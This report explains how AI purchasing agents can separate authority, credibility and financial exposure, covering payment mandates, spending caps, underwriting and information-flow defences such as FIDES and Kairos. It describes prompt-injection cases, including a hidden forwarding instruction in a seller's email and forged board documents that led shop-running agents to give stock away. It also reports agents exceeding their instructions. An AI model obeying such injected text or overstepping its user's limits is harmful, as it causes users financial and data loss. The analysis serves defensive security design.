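- **Credibility:** A log of 20 similar prepaid jobs shows that the electrician finished either 18 or 10 of them by the promised day and abandoned the rest.
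- **Exposure:** If the electrician abandons the job, Dana loses either the whole $400 or only $40, because the payment service refunds the rest.

With two versions of each fact, there are eight conditions. The rules about caution and confidentiality stay the same in all of them, and the prompt never mentions trust. A correct agent would respond like this:

| What the researcher changes | Delivery time | Estimated chance of finishing by Friday | Early payment |
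|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Afternoon only if the electrician may change it | No effect | No effect |
| Credibility | No effect | About 90% or 50% | Better record favours paying early |
| Exposure | No effect | No effect | Smaller possible loss favours paying early |

Paying early saves $60. By the earlier formula, the agent should do it only if the chance of success exceeds 400 / 460, or 87%, when Dana could lose all $400, and 40 / 100, or 40%, when she could lose only $40. The agent should pay early whenever the record is good, but with the poor record only if most of the payment is refundable. The effect of credibility on this decision should depend on exposure, so the experiment shouldn't require every component to affect only one outcome.

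The cells marked "no effect" matter most because they test whether the agent keeps the components separate. The agent is treating reliability as authority if a better record makes it accept the afternoon delivery without Dana's permission, and it is treating authority as evidence if Dana's grant makes it more confident about Friday. An agent that makes neither mistake already keeps the components separate, at least in this task, so outside controls would have to be justified by other risks, such as prompt injection.

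Since stated trust can differ from behaviour, the agent should also have to act on its estimate, for example by booking furniture movers for Friday or Monday. The researcher can set the costs so that Friday is the better choice only if the chance of finishing exceeds 70%.

A second version could involve data instead of money. The electrician would ask for the door code, which the job requires, and for Dana's card number, which it doesn't. Scoring both answers would penalise an agent that withholds everything as well as one that shares too much.

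With 50 variations of the story and five runs of each, every condition would have 250 results per model. If the runs were independent, the standard error of a rate near 50% would be about three percentage points. Runs of the same variation probably aren't independent, so adding variations would be more useful than repeating them.

Finally, the researcher could add a condition that leaves all three facts unchanged and tells the agent only that it trusts the electrician very much. Comparing the outcomes would show whether those words make an agent obey more, believe more or risk more. The trust paradox experiment couldn't separate these effects.

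## How banks, payment systems and live trials limit losses

When banks lend money, they estimate how likely the borrower is to default and decide separately how much money to put at risk.

### What a bank can lose on one borrower

A bank that lends to the lamp seller estimates three quantities:

- **Probability of default** is the chance that the seller fails to repay, usually within a year.
- **Exposure at default** is what the seller will owe at that point. It can be more than the seller owes today, because businesses in trouble tend to draw on their unused credit.
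- **Loss given default** is the share of that debt the bank never recovers, even after it sells any collateral.

The expected loss is the product of the probability of default, the loss given default and the exposure at default. Suppose the seller has a credit line of $100,000, has borrowed $60,000, and would probably draw half of the rest before failing. The exposure at default is then $80,000. If the probability of default is 2% and the loss given default is 45%, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.45 × $80,000, or $720. If the seller defaults, the bank loses $36,000.

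The probability of default measures the credibility of the promise to repay. The other two quantities together give exposure in the sense used for Dana's order. Better collateral might cut the loss given default to 10%, which would lower the expected loss to $160 even though the seller is no more likely to repay.

A bank can cover expected losses by charging interest, but this works only if it spreads its lending. If every borrower has a 1% chance of defaulting and the bank recovers nothing from a default, a hundred loans of $1 million have the same expected loss as a single loan of $100 million, which is $1 million. A bank with $50 million of capital would survive the small loans unless about half of the borrowers defaulted, but the single loan would have a 1% chance of ruining it.

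The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulators, limits how much a bank may have at stake with one counterparty. Its 2014 large-exposures standard sets the limit at 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. The limit is 15% for exposures between the world's most important banks. An excellent credit rating doesn't raise the limit, but the standard exempts exposures to governments and central banks.

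The cap depends on how large a loss the lender can survive, so better information about the borrower doesn't change it. Dana's equivalent cap is the most her firm could afford to lose to one seller. A good delivery record might justify a bigger prepayment, but only up to that amount.

The standard also treats connected companies as one counterparty, for example if one controls the other. Likewise, if a seller has five accounts, they should share one limit. If a bank reduces its exposure to a borrower by relying on someone else's guarantee, it has to count an exposure to the guarantor instead, because the guarantor may also fail.

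### What a signed mandate records

When an agent pays a seller, the seller and the card company can't see what the user told the agent. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer receives a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier, but the instruction not to buy stays with the agent's provider. Each company's records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

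The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced with PayPal and others in 2025, addresses this gap with signed records called mandates. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, describe a mandate as a credential that captures the user's authorization and its context, such as a spending cap or a summary of the cart. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, distinguish three kinds:

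- A **Cart Mandate** records the user's approval of a particular cart, which the merchant has also signed. Dana might approve forty lamps at $38 each from a named seller.
- An **Intent Mandate** records in advance what the agent may buy while the user is away, such as up to forty desk lamps for at most $2,000.
- A **Payment Mandate** tells the payment companies that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

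These records would settle some disputes about the lamp order and leave others open:

| What goes wrong | What the mandates can establish |
|---|---|
| Tom gets the agent to order sixty lamps | Dana authorised only forty |
| The seller charges $45 a lamp | The seller signed a cart at $38 |
| The seller lied about a rival's lamp being discontinued | Dana authorised the purchase |
| The agent chose lamps that are too dim for the office | The purchase was within her limits |
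| The seller goes bankrupt before delivery | Dana authorised the payment, but this doesn't get her money back |

In the second case, the merchant's signature makes the quote more credible because it turns the quote into a commitment that Dana can enforce. It doesn't make the remark about the rival more credible, because that remark isn't part of the cart. Hu and Rong likewise point out that a mandate is evidence that an action was authorized, not that the agent reasoned correctly.

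In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) describes a family holiday that goes wrong even though every payment is authorised and every merchant delivers. The agent stays within its $5,000 budget but books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Wagman, who founded an AI company, wants mandates to include the user's priorities and conditions such as asking before any nonrefundable purchase. That condition would have caught the flights, and it would limit exposure because a refundable mistake costs less. To spot the missing bags, the agent would still need to read the airline's offer sceptically.

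More detailed mandates also depend on correctly translating what the user said. Fortune's article proposes a system in which the agent's provider turns a request into limits that other companies can enforce, such as "no purchase", and the user approves them before the agent starts. If Dana misses a mistake when approving them, the wrong limits will carry a valid signature.

Mandates can also reveal too much. An Intent Mandate may show the seller Dana's $2,000 ceiling. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which Hua and colleagues compare with AP2, splits the final credential in two. The payment network receives the payment part and the merchant receives the checkout part, so each can check the constraints that apply to it without seeing all of the other's data. The network could then enforce a price ceiling that the merchant never sees.

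### Spending limits at shops and banks in 2026

Several large companies introduced simpler controls in the autumn of 2026. On October 21, Walmart announced "Agent Profiles", along with a gateway for agents and new terms for their use (*Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*, 2026). It planned to launch the profiles within a month, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Customers would register each assistant as a separate profile in their account, which they could delete at any time. They could approve every purchase or let the assistant buy on its own up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200. Walmart compared this to adding an authorised user to a credit card. Rijo's *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (2026) reported that the agents never see card numbers.

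A separate profile makes authority easier to trace, because the agent no longer looks like the customer. The spending limit caps losses from the agent's own mistakes as well as from someone else's deception. It needs to cover total spending over some period, since a limit of $100 per order would still allow ten orders of $100.

*AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that the payments processor FIS has recommended a similar control, which is to give individual agents virtual cards. Each card would have a spending limit, a list of permitted merchants and an expiry date. The payment system would enforce these limits outside the model, so a prompt injection couldn't raise them even if it made the agent try to spend more.

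Some companies keep a person involved in each purchase, as ChatGPT Wallet does. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's Claude Duet also makes online purchases with the user's approval. Wagman argues that approval of every purchase won't last, because an agent that needs it only speeds up checkout. But a $1,520 order from an unknown seller is worth a minute of Dana's time. Approval can also rest on bad information. If the agent repeats the seller's false remark about the rival, Dana may approve the order because of it.

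Amazon excluded outside agents altogether. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, and told users that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use.

Large US banks were nearly as strict:

- **JPMorgan Chase** blocks outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them, as its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, reports that Dimon cited security risks.
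- **Citigroup** doesn't let third-party agents log in or make transactions, but customers can still give some data-sharing services limited, read-only access. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, quotes the bank's aim of protecting accounts and information.
- **Bank of America** is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. Albu reports that the bank wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

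An agent that logs in with a customer's password can do everything the customer can. The bank can't tell whether the customer asked the agent only to check a balance. Blocking such logins is a crude answer to a real problem of authority, and it also stops agents from making payments their users want. Citigroup's exception separates two kinds of exposure, since a service with read-only access can leak a customer's data but can't move the money.

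The bans are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* relays an Axios report that some agents had reached customer accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, but Reuters couldn't immediately verify it. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu notes that they have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay customers more interest.

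### Compensation without more trust

A spending limit reduces the size of a loss, while insurance shifts the loss to someone else. Hua and colleagues propose an Agentic Risk Standard that combines escrow, collateral and underwriting for work done by agents. In escrow, a third party holds a payment until the seller has met agreed conditions. An underwriter accepts a specified risk in return for a premium.

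Their running example is a user who wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

1. The user and the agent's provider sign an agreement that sets out the task, the deadline, the test for success and a fee of $2.
2. The user places the fee in escrow.
3. An underwriter assesses the risk of handing over the $10. It quotes a premium of $0.20 and asks the provider for $1 in collateral.
4. If the user pays the premium and the provider posts the collateral, the system can release the $10. If the provider refuses, the user has to either cancel or explicitly accept the whole risk.
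5. An evaluator checks the bank's receipt against the agreement. If the agent did the job, the provider receives the fee. If the agent failed in a way that the policy covers, the provider may forfeit its collateral, and the underwriter reimburses the user up to the policy's limit.

Escrow is enough for tasks that put only the fee at risk. It would suit most of Dana's order, because the $1,520 could stay in escrow until the lamps arrive.

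In a bank's terms, the standard mainly lowers the loss given default. Like payment on delivery, it would let Dana buy from an unreliable seller without giving her any reason to believe what the seller says. The terms that an underwriter offers do contain some evidence about the seller, but they are easy to misread. In the paper's pricing model, the underwriter asks for more collateral as its estimate of the risk *p* rises, and charges for the part that the collateral doesn't cover:

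premium = *p* × (1 − share covered by collateral) × amount × (1 + markup)

Before markup, the premium on a $1,520 prepayment would be about $41 for a seller with a 3% risk and collateral covering 10% of the payment, but $38 for a seller with a 50% risk and collateral covering 95%. An agent that took the lower premium as a sign of honesty would choose the riskier seller.

Hua and colleagues tested this model in a simulation of 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter estimated risk perfectly and charged no markup, users bought cover for about 45% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. A 10% markup made it solvent. With a 100% markup, users covered only 13% of jobs and their average loss fell by 24%. The loss figures leave out the premiums users paid, so they overstate how much better off users were.

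The number of failures also fell, by between 12% and 23%, because fewer risky jobs went ahead. Some providers refused to post collateral, and some users then cancelled. The agents had not become more reliable, and the same process would have stopped some jobs that would have succeeded.

Users' losses fell the most, by up to 91%, when the underwriter missed nearly all the risk and sold cover for almost nothing. In the most extreme case, it finished with a deficit of 67,483. The simulation counts those users as fully compensated, although a real underwriter with that deficit couldn't have paid them all. The Basel standard covers this risk by requiring a bank to count its exposure to a guarantor. Dana's agent would also need a limit on its exposure to the underwriter.

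The standard's rules for releasing money also mix exposure with authority. If an assistant is acting for a user, it must approve the release together with either the user or the underwriter. The underwriter can therefore approve in the user's place, even though its expertise is in pricing risk and it has no say over what the user wants. The user has some protection because cover begins only once the user has personally paid the premium. It would be safer to treat that payment as permission only for the transaction described in the agreement.

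Hua and colleagues acknowledge that estimating risk is the hard part, and that some harms, including loss of privacy, have no agreed price. The simulation used invented failure rates and user behaviour, so it can show how premiums, collateral and solvency affect one another, but it can't predict how much a real market would save.

### Six mechanisms and the questions they answer

Escrow and mandates are examples of broader ways to make dealings between agents safer. Hu and Rong compare six of these, using existing protocols and earlier research, and conclude that none is enough by itself. The mechanisms answer different questions, which is one reason to combine them:

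| Mechanism | What it provides | Main component | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential about identity, ability or permission | Credibility; authority if a principal issued it as a grant | May be out of date, or the issuer may be careless |
| Claim | An agent's description of itself | Credibility, but very little | Anyone can write one |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what an agent did | Credibility of that specific claim | Can prove that a harmful action took place exactly as planned |
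| Stake | Money that an agent forfeits if it misbehaves | Exposure, if the victim receives it; credibility, through incentives | Someone has to detect the misbehaviour |
| Reputation | Ratings and records of past dealings | Credibility | Fake reviews, new identities and sudden betrayal |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what an agent can do | Exposure; also enforces authority | May block useful actions |

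A credential supports authority only if it grants permission to do something, as Dana's signed permission to change the delivery time does. An electrician's certificate of qualification grants no permission. Hu and Rong's term "Brief" covers both, so software that only checks whether a credential is valid could confuse them.

A stake can affect both credibility and exposure, depending on its size and on who receives it. Suppose the lamp seller puts up $500 and then keeps Dana's $1,520 without delivering. After forfeiting the stake, it still gains $1,020 if it has no other costs, so the stake gives it too little reason to be honest. Dana's loss falls to $1,020 if she receives the $500, but she loses the full $1,520 if the stake goes to the people who run the marketplace.

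Hu and Rong recommend stronger safeguards for actions that could do more harm. They would let reputation influence which agent gets a job and how often its work is checked, but not replace proof for high-stakes actions. This fits the separation of credibility from authority. But they also suggest trust tiers in which an agent gains privileges through better credentials, more proof, a larger stake and a better reputation. Like graduated authority, such tiers suit payment limits but not the right to change Dana's order.

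### Two shops run by Claude

In a live trial in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's account, *Project Vend*, reports that employees persuaded the agent over Slack to issue numerous discount codes, and that it gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. Nearly all the customers were staff, and after an employee questioned the staff discount, the agent announced that it would end the discounts. It was offering them again within days.

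The customers had no authority over prices, but they did not need any to ask for a discount, and many of their requests contained no false claim. The agent therefore failed mainly on exposure, because nothing stopped it from selling below cost.

A later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, described in Joanna Stern's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), included clearer deception. One journalist invented a company rule, told the agent it was breaking that rule, and said it should stop charging for goods. The agent set its prices to zero. For a second attempt, the developers added another agent as the shop's chief executive to supervise the first. A reporter then produced forged board documents purporting to suspend the chief executive's powers and halt sales for profit. The agents eventually accepted the documents and made everything free again. The business finished more than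 $1,000 in debt.

The three components help to locate what went wrong:

| Event | Authority | Credibility | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees ask for discounts | They couldn't set prices, but they could ask | Often no false claim | No minimum price |
| Journalist invents a rule | A customer gave an order about prices | The agent believed a rule existed without checking | Prices could fall to zero |
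| Reporter forges board documents | No real board had made the decision | The agents accepted the documents as genuine | Prices could fall to zero |

The last two cases involve both authority and credibility, because the journalists made false claims about who had given an order. A real board might well have had the power to suspend sales. The agents erred by accepting evidence of the board's decision from a journalist who wanted free goods, without confirming it through a channel that the journalist didn't control. A second agent was a poor safeguard because it could read the same forged documents and make the same mistake.

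A single trial can establish that a failure is possible, and these two make it hard to argue that only contrived laboratory prompts cause such failures. They don't show how often agents fail in ordinary shops, because the journalists were deliberately trying to break the system and the models are now old. Nobody repeated the same attacks on an otherwise identical agent with better controls, so the trials also don't measure how much any particular control would have saved. Still, the way the losses happened suggests one control. If the payment software had refused any sale below cost without the owner's approval, the agents could not have given the stock away on the strength of the forged documents alone, even if they believed them.

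## Setting and enforcing the three limits for each counterparty

A purchasing agent needs limits as firm as a minimum price set in a shop's payment software, but they have to differ for each party. Dana's colleague may need a say in where the lamps go, her accountant needs to see the invoices, and a seller needs payment from her.

### An envelope for five parties

The table shows an operating envelope for Dana's agent while it buys the forty lamps. It is an illustration with invented figures, not a recommendation. "Money at risk" means money the agent has paid for goods that haven't arrived.

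| Party | May direct the agent to | Credibility by topic | Money at risk | Data it may receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana (user) | Buy, change or cancel the order, and change this table, until she closes the task | High on the office's needs, moderate on deliveries, which the agent can look up | Her own money | Everything |
| Tom (colleague) | Choose which of the firm's two offices receives the lamps, until Friday | High on the branch's desks, low on prices | None | The order and the delivery date |
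| Accountant | Put a payment on hold, until the end of the tax year | High on tax and invoices, low on lamps | None | Invoices and payment dates |
| Known shop | Nothing | High on its own prices and deliveries, low on rivals | $1,600 per order and in total | Dana's name and the delivery address |
| Unknown seller | Nothing | Moderate on a price in a binding quote, low on everything else | $500 per order; $1,000 in total for all unknown sellers together | The delivery address, once the agent has ordered |

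Dana's budget of $2,000 applies on top of these limits.

The agent has to check the second column when it acts, not only when a message arrives. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, describe a case where a company may revoke its agent's authority after the agent asks a cloud provider to renew a service. Similarly, if Dana withdraws Tom's permission an hour after he writes, an agent that checked only when his message arrived would still follow it.

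### Three requests

Tom asks the agent to send the lamps to the branch and to order sixty of them, because the branch has sixty desks. The agent goes through the request like this:

1. **Identity.** The message comes from Tom's account on the firm's own system.
2. **Authority.** Tom may choose between the two offices until Friday, but he may not change the quantity.
3. **Credibility.** He is reliable about the branch's desks, so the agent accepts that there are sixty.
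4. **Exposure.** Sixty lamps at $38 would cost $2,280, which is over Dana's budget.
5. **Action.** The agent changes the address, keeps the order at forty and tells Dana about the desks.

The accountant then asks for the lamp invoices and Dana's card number, to match them with the firm's card statement. The agent confirms who is writing and has no reason to doubt the explanation. The accountant has no authority to demand documents, but doesn't need any, because Dana has already allowed the agent to share invoices. The card number isn't on the accountant's list. The last four digits would be enough to identify the card on a statement, so the agent sends the invoices and asks Dana whether it may add those digits.

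Finally, an unknown seller offers forty lamps at $33 each if the agent pays the full $1,320 today. The seller also says the known shop no longer sells its $38 lamp. The demand for payment today is a condition of the offer, not an order, and Dana's instruction to buy lamps covers accepting a reasonable offer. The agent gives some weight to the price because the quote is binding. It gives almost none to the claim about the shop, so it checks the shop's page and finds the lamp still on sale. The prepayment exceeds the $500 limit, so the agent offers to pay on delivery or to prepay $495 for fifteen lamps. If the seller refuses both, the agent buys from the shop.

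### How much money to put at risk

The agent may have given up a $200 saving by refusing to prepay. Dana can't judge whether that was sensible without a way to work out an acceptable loss.

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, starts from a case at Hambros, a London merchant bank. A Norwegian shipowner telephoned on a Friday afternoon and needed £200,000 within half an hour, because a shipyard in Amsterdam wouldn't release his ship without payment. The manager arranged the money within minutes, without a contract. Coleman argues that such a decision depends on the same three quantities as a bet: the chance *p* that the other party proves trustworthy, the gain *G* if it does and the loss *L* if it doesn't. His condition for placing trust is the same as the earlier formula for prepayments, and solving it for *L* gives the largest loss worth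 risking:

*L* < *G* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

For a lender who stands to gain £10, the limit depends on *p* as follows:

| Chance of repayment | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | £90 |
| 0.95 | £190 |
| 0.98 | £490 |
| 0.99 | £990 |
| 0.999 | £9,990 |

Increasing *p* from 0.90 to 0.91 raises the limit by about £11, while increasing *p* from 0.98 to 0.99 raises it by £500. The limit is therefore most sensitive to errors in *p* when the other party looks most reliable. Coleman points out that *p* is often the least well known of the three quantities.

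A long record doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a seller has completed 100 orders without a failure. A seller who delivers 99% of the time is only about 2.8 times as likely to achieve this as one who delivers 98% of the time, yet the acceptable loss for the first is twice as large. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record is also compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%, which would reduce the limit to around £330.

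The agent can do little more than guess *p* for the unknown seller. If it puts *p* at 0.90, the $200 saving justifies risking up to $1,800, so the agent should prepay the $1,320. If it puts *p* at 0.85, the limit falls to $1,133, so it should refuse. Dana's $500 cap, like the Basel limit on a bank's exposure to one borrower, depends on how much she can afford to lose, not on this guess.

A fixed cap matters even more against last-mile betrayal. Suppose 5% of sellers always deliver small orders but plan to cheat on a large one, while honest sellers deliver 98% of orders of any size. After twenty small orders without a failure, the chance that the seller is a cheat rises from 5% to 7.3%, because an honest seller might well have failed at least once by then. The chance that a large order arrives is about 91%.

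An agent that only counts deliveries would set the limit too high. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After twenty successes, it puts *p* at 21/22, or about 0.95. If a large order saves $120, the agent would then risk up to $2,520, although the correct limit is about $1,190, so it would prepay $1,520 when it shouldn't. Each successful delivery adds another $120 to the limit under this rule, so a cheat who knew the rule would need only twelve honest deliveries before asking for $1,520.

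The cap limits the cheat to $500 on one order and may also discourage the attempt. A seller who expects to earn $600 from Dana's future orders would lose by keeping a $500 prepayment, unless the seller can return under another name. Moving a seller from the unknown row to the known row raises the cap, which brings back some of the danger. Dana should make that decision herself, and $1,600 should still be a sum her firm can afford to lose.

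The cumulative limit of $1,000 stops the agent from making forty separate prepayments of $38. All unknown sellers share this limit, in case several accounts belong to one person. If a delivery fails, the lost money should still count as money at risk until Dana writes it off. Otherwise, the next dishonest seller could take another $1,000.

### Limits on data

A money limit becomes available again as goods arrive, but the agent can't take back a door code, so it has to count all the information a party has ever received. The office's address, the door code and the hours when the building is empty may each seem harmless in separate messages, but together they are enough for a burglary.

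Whether to share data depends on both the recipient's honesty and the task's need for the data. Under Coleman's condition, if the task doesn't need the accountant to have the card number, the gain from sharing it is zero, so the acceptable loss is also zero at any value of *p* below 1, and even an extremely honest accountant shouldn't receive it.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes that the only trusted recipient at first should be the person whom the data concerns. Others become trusted when that person approves them, and an unknown party has to go through an authorisation step. For a message to an untrusted party, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records and clears it only if the two are unrelated. The design always permits messages to trusted parties, so if Dana trusted the accountant in this sense, the agent could send the card number as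 well as the invoices. She therefore needs a list of the items each recipient may receive.

A substitute can sometimes make a disclosure temporary. Dana's agent could give the courier a door code that works only on the morning of the delivery, so keeping the code would not let the courier in later.

### How the three settings interact

The agent can combine the money limits with credibility by taking the smallest of three amounts:

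- the cap per order
- the total cap, minus the money already at risk
- *G* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Credibility affects only the last of these amounts, so a worse record can push the limit below the cap, but a better one can't raise it above. In the offer of fifteen lamps for $495, the saving is $75. If *p* is 0.90, the third amount is $675, so the limit is the $500 cap. If bad reviews lower *p* to 0.80, the third amount drops to $300, which is less than the price, and the agent shouldn't prepay. Ordering fewer lamps wouldn't help, because the saving, and with it the third amount, would shrink in proportion to the price.

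Only Dana can raise a cap, directly or through a rule she set in advance. A party's good record also doesn't allow the agent to add items to the list of what that party may receive, though a bad record is a good reason to stop sharing items already on it.

A counterparty never gains authority through good conduct, and having authority doesn't remove the limits on credibility and exposure. If Dana lets Tom choose the seller and he picks an unknown one, the $500 cap still applies, and his choice is no evidence that the seller is honest.

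### From written limits to enforced ones

The easiest way to apply these limits is to write them into the agent's instructions. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) found in *Preference Is Not Permission* that this works well for a price ceiling. They had sixteen models shop for a user who had set a ceiling for automatic purchases. When the user's instructions left the models fairly free to act, they went ahead with 91% to 99% of otherwise suitable purchases at prices between 12% and 90% of the ceiling, but only 0.4% at 120% of the ceiling.

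The models were much worse at stopping for less definite reasons. Many bought products when the information about the user's main concern was missing or contradictory. In 60% of these cases, the model had recorded the problem with the evidence but bought the product anyway. The tests also included no attacker who tried to change the ceiling, so they don't show that a written limit would withstand a prompt injection the way a cap in the payment software would.

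Software can enforce the authority and data columns with labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, presents FIDES, a system that combines secrecy and integrity labels in the tradition of Bell–LaPadula and Biba. A secrecy label can list everyone who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label can list everyone who may have written it. If the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both can read the result, and anyone who may have written either counts as a possible writer of the result.

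These lists fit the envelope quite well. Dana's software could accept a new delivery office if only Dana or Tom could have written the request, and a new quantity only if Dana alone could have written it. A message that combines an invoice with the card number could go only to Dana, because the accountant may read only the invoice. Neither kind of label contains an amount of money, but Costa and colleagues note that the system could also check the history of the agent's actions, which a cumulative budget requires.

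### Following a price through FIDES

Suppose Dana asks her agent to send the accountant the price from the unknown seller's latest email. The email gives a price of $33 and contains a hidden line that tells agents to forward all invoices to another address. In FIDES, the price would travel like this:

1. Dana's request enters the conversation with the label "trusted".
2. The planner, which is the model that chooses the agent's actions, asks for the email. The software labels the email's text "untrusted".
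3. Because the text is less trusted than the conversation so far, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner never reads the hidden line.
4. The planner asks a second, quarantined model to extract the price. This model reads the email but has no tools, so it can't forward anything. Its answer, $33, goes into another untrusted variable.
5. The planner requests a message to the accountant that contains this second variable. The software checks that the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient depend only on trusted text. They do, because both come from Dana's request.
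6. The software replaces the variable's name with $33 and sends the message.

Even if the email's label lists only Dana and the seller as readers, a policy can allow the message on the grounds that a trusted request to share something is probably intentional.

A purchase is harder because the agent has to act on what it reads. If Dana says "buy if the price is below $38", the planner can query the quarantined model for a yes or no. FIDES can label the answer as a yes or no, and a policy may let the planner see it because a single yes or no can't contain a hidden instruction. But if the seller's bank account number also comes from the email, a policy that requires a trusted recipient will block the payment. Dana would then have to confirm the account number, or the agent would have to find it in a trusted record.

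*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) traces this division between a planner and a quarantined model to the programmer Simon Willison, and notes that CaMeL, another label-based system, also uses it. CaMeL writes a program from the user's request before the task begins, and what it reads later can't change that plan. FIDES instead lets the planner open a variable and read the contents. The whole conversation then becomes untrusted, and the software blocks consequential actions such as payments.

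If Dana tells the agent to follow the steps on the firm's purchasing page, CaMeL can't plan the steps because it hasn't read them. FIDES can read the page, but if the page counts as untrusted, the agent can't pay without approval after reading it.

### What strict labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with 36 possible attacks. An unprotected agent carried out 152 injected instructions, while FIDES with its policies switched on carried out none. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and concluded that none was a genuine breach.

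The cost was a large drop in completed tasks when there was no attack:

| Type of task | Unprotected agent | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 53% |
| Messaging | 93% | 48% |

Some of these failures came from the model's mistakes with variables, and a stronger reasoning model, o1, raised the figure for travel to 68%. Others were intended, such as those on the many banking tasks that ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A system that blocks such instructions will also block Dana's purchasing page.

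Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to this comparison. Real agents usually ask a person before they take a consequential action, so an unprotected agent that completes 99% of its tasks may do so only with a lot of human help. They therefore also counted how often each design would need a person. Their own design, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but tells the planner which labels and policies apply, so that it can look for a plan that doesn't break them. With GPT-5, the results on AgentDojo were:

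| Design | Tasks completed with human help | Tasks completed without it | Human interventions in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 72% | 35% | 52 |
| Approval only when labels require it | 72% | 43% | 40 |
| FIDES | 79% | 57% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 80% | 73% | 7 |

In this comparison, labels let the agent do more work on its own. But Prudentia's advantage over FIDES depends on the model. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed half as many interventions as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks. It completed more tasks than FIDES with GPT-4o but needed about 24 interventions, compared with 8 for FIDES.

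Kolluri and colleagues assumed, without testing real people, that a person would approve the actions needed for a legitimate task and stop any that came from an attack. The absence of successful attacks on AgentDojo follows partly from this assumption. They measured security on a second benchmark, WASP, where agents use simulated websites. Attacks diverted unprotected agents in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model. None succeeded against Prudentia, which also needed no human help. But the legitimate tasks were only to post a comment or vote for a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

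Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because the agent can ask the user to vouch for a text instead of approving each action. Suppose an email lists ten jobs. The agent can ask Dana once whether she vouches for the email, and if she does, the text becomes trusted and the agent can do all ten. But if an attacker has added an eleventh job, her answer covers that too. Vouching is therefore better suited to a short text that she will read to the end than to a long page with payment instructions.

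Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer the equivalent for secrets, which would let one answer release a piece of data for any later use. Whether sharing private information is appropriate depends on the situation, so the agent has to ask about each disclosure. This is consistent with treating data more strictly than money.

### Holding an action instead of refusing it

Another way to avoid needless refusals is to delay the decision. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) places a monitor at the edge of the isolated computer on which an agent runs, so everything the agent sends out must pass through it. The monitor refuses any action that a rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that steer it, such as the recipient, come from trusted sources and the recipient is allowed to have the data. It holds many of the remaining actions while the agent carries on as if they had gone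 through. A separate decision-maker later looks at the task and at what has happened since, then releases or cancels each held action.

If Dana's agent tried to email the order to an address from a seller's page, Kairos would hold the message. If the agent then tried to send the invoices to the same address, the decision-maker would have a much better reason to cancel both. A message can be held only until it leaves the system, and its effects on an outside party generally can't be undone after that.

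The researchers tested Kairos on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the decision-maker:

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed when there is no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

A version of Kairos that refused every action it would otherwise have held for review completed only 42.7% of tasks and was no more secure, within the margin of error. Strict labels therefore block useful work when they lead to flat refusals, but much less when the system can hold an action and review it. *APPA* (2026) similarly replaces refusals with remedies, such as permission for a single action or a separate run of the agent that handles the untrusted text.

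Delaying the decision can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Kairos completed 37% during attacks, compared with 56% for an unprotected agent, because later steps often depended on actions it was holding. When attackers could rewrite their injections over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the decision-maker mistook the document's instructions for the user's.

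Hempel and colleagues ran all the tests without people, so their results include no count of human approvals. The policy released 83% of actions by itself when there was no attack, and a person in the decision-maker's place would have had to review the rest.

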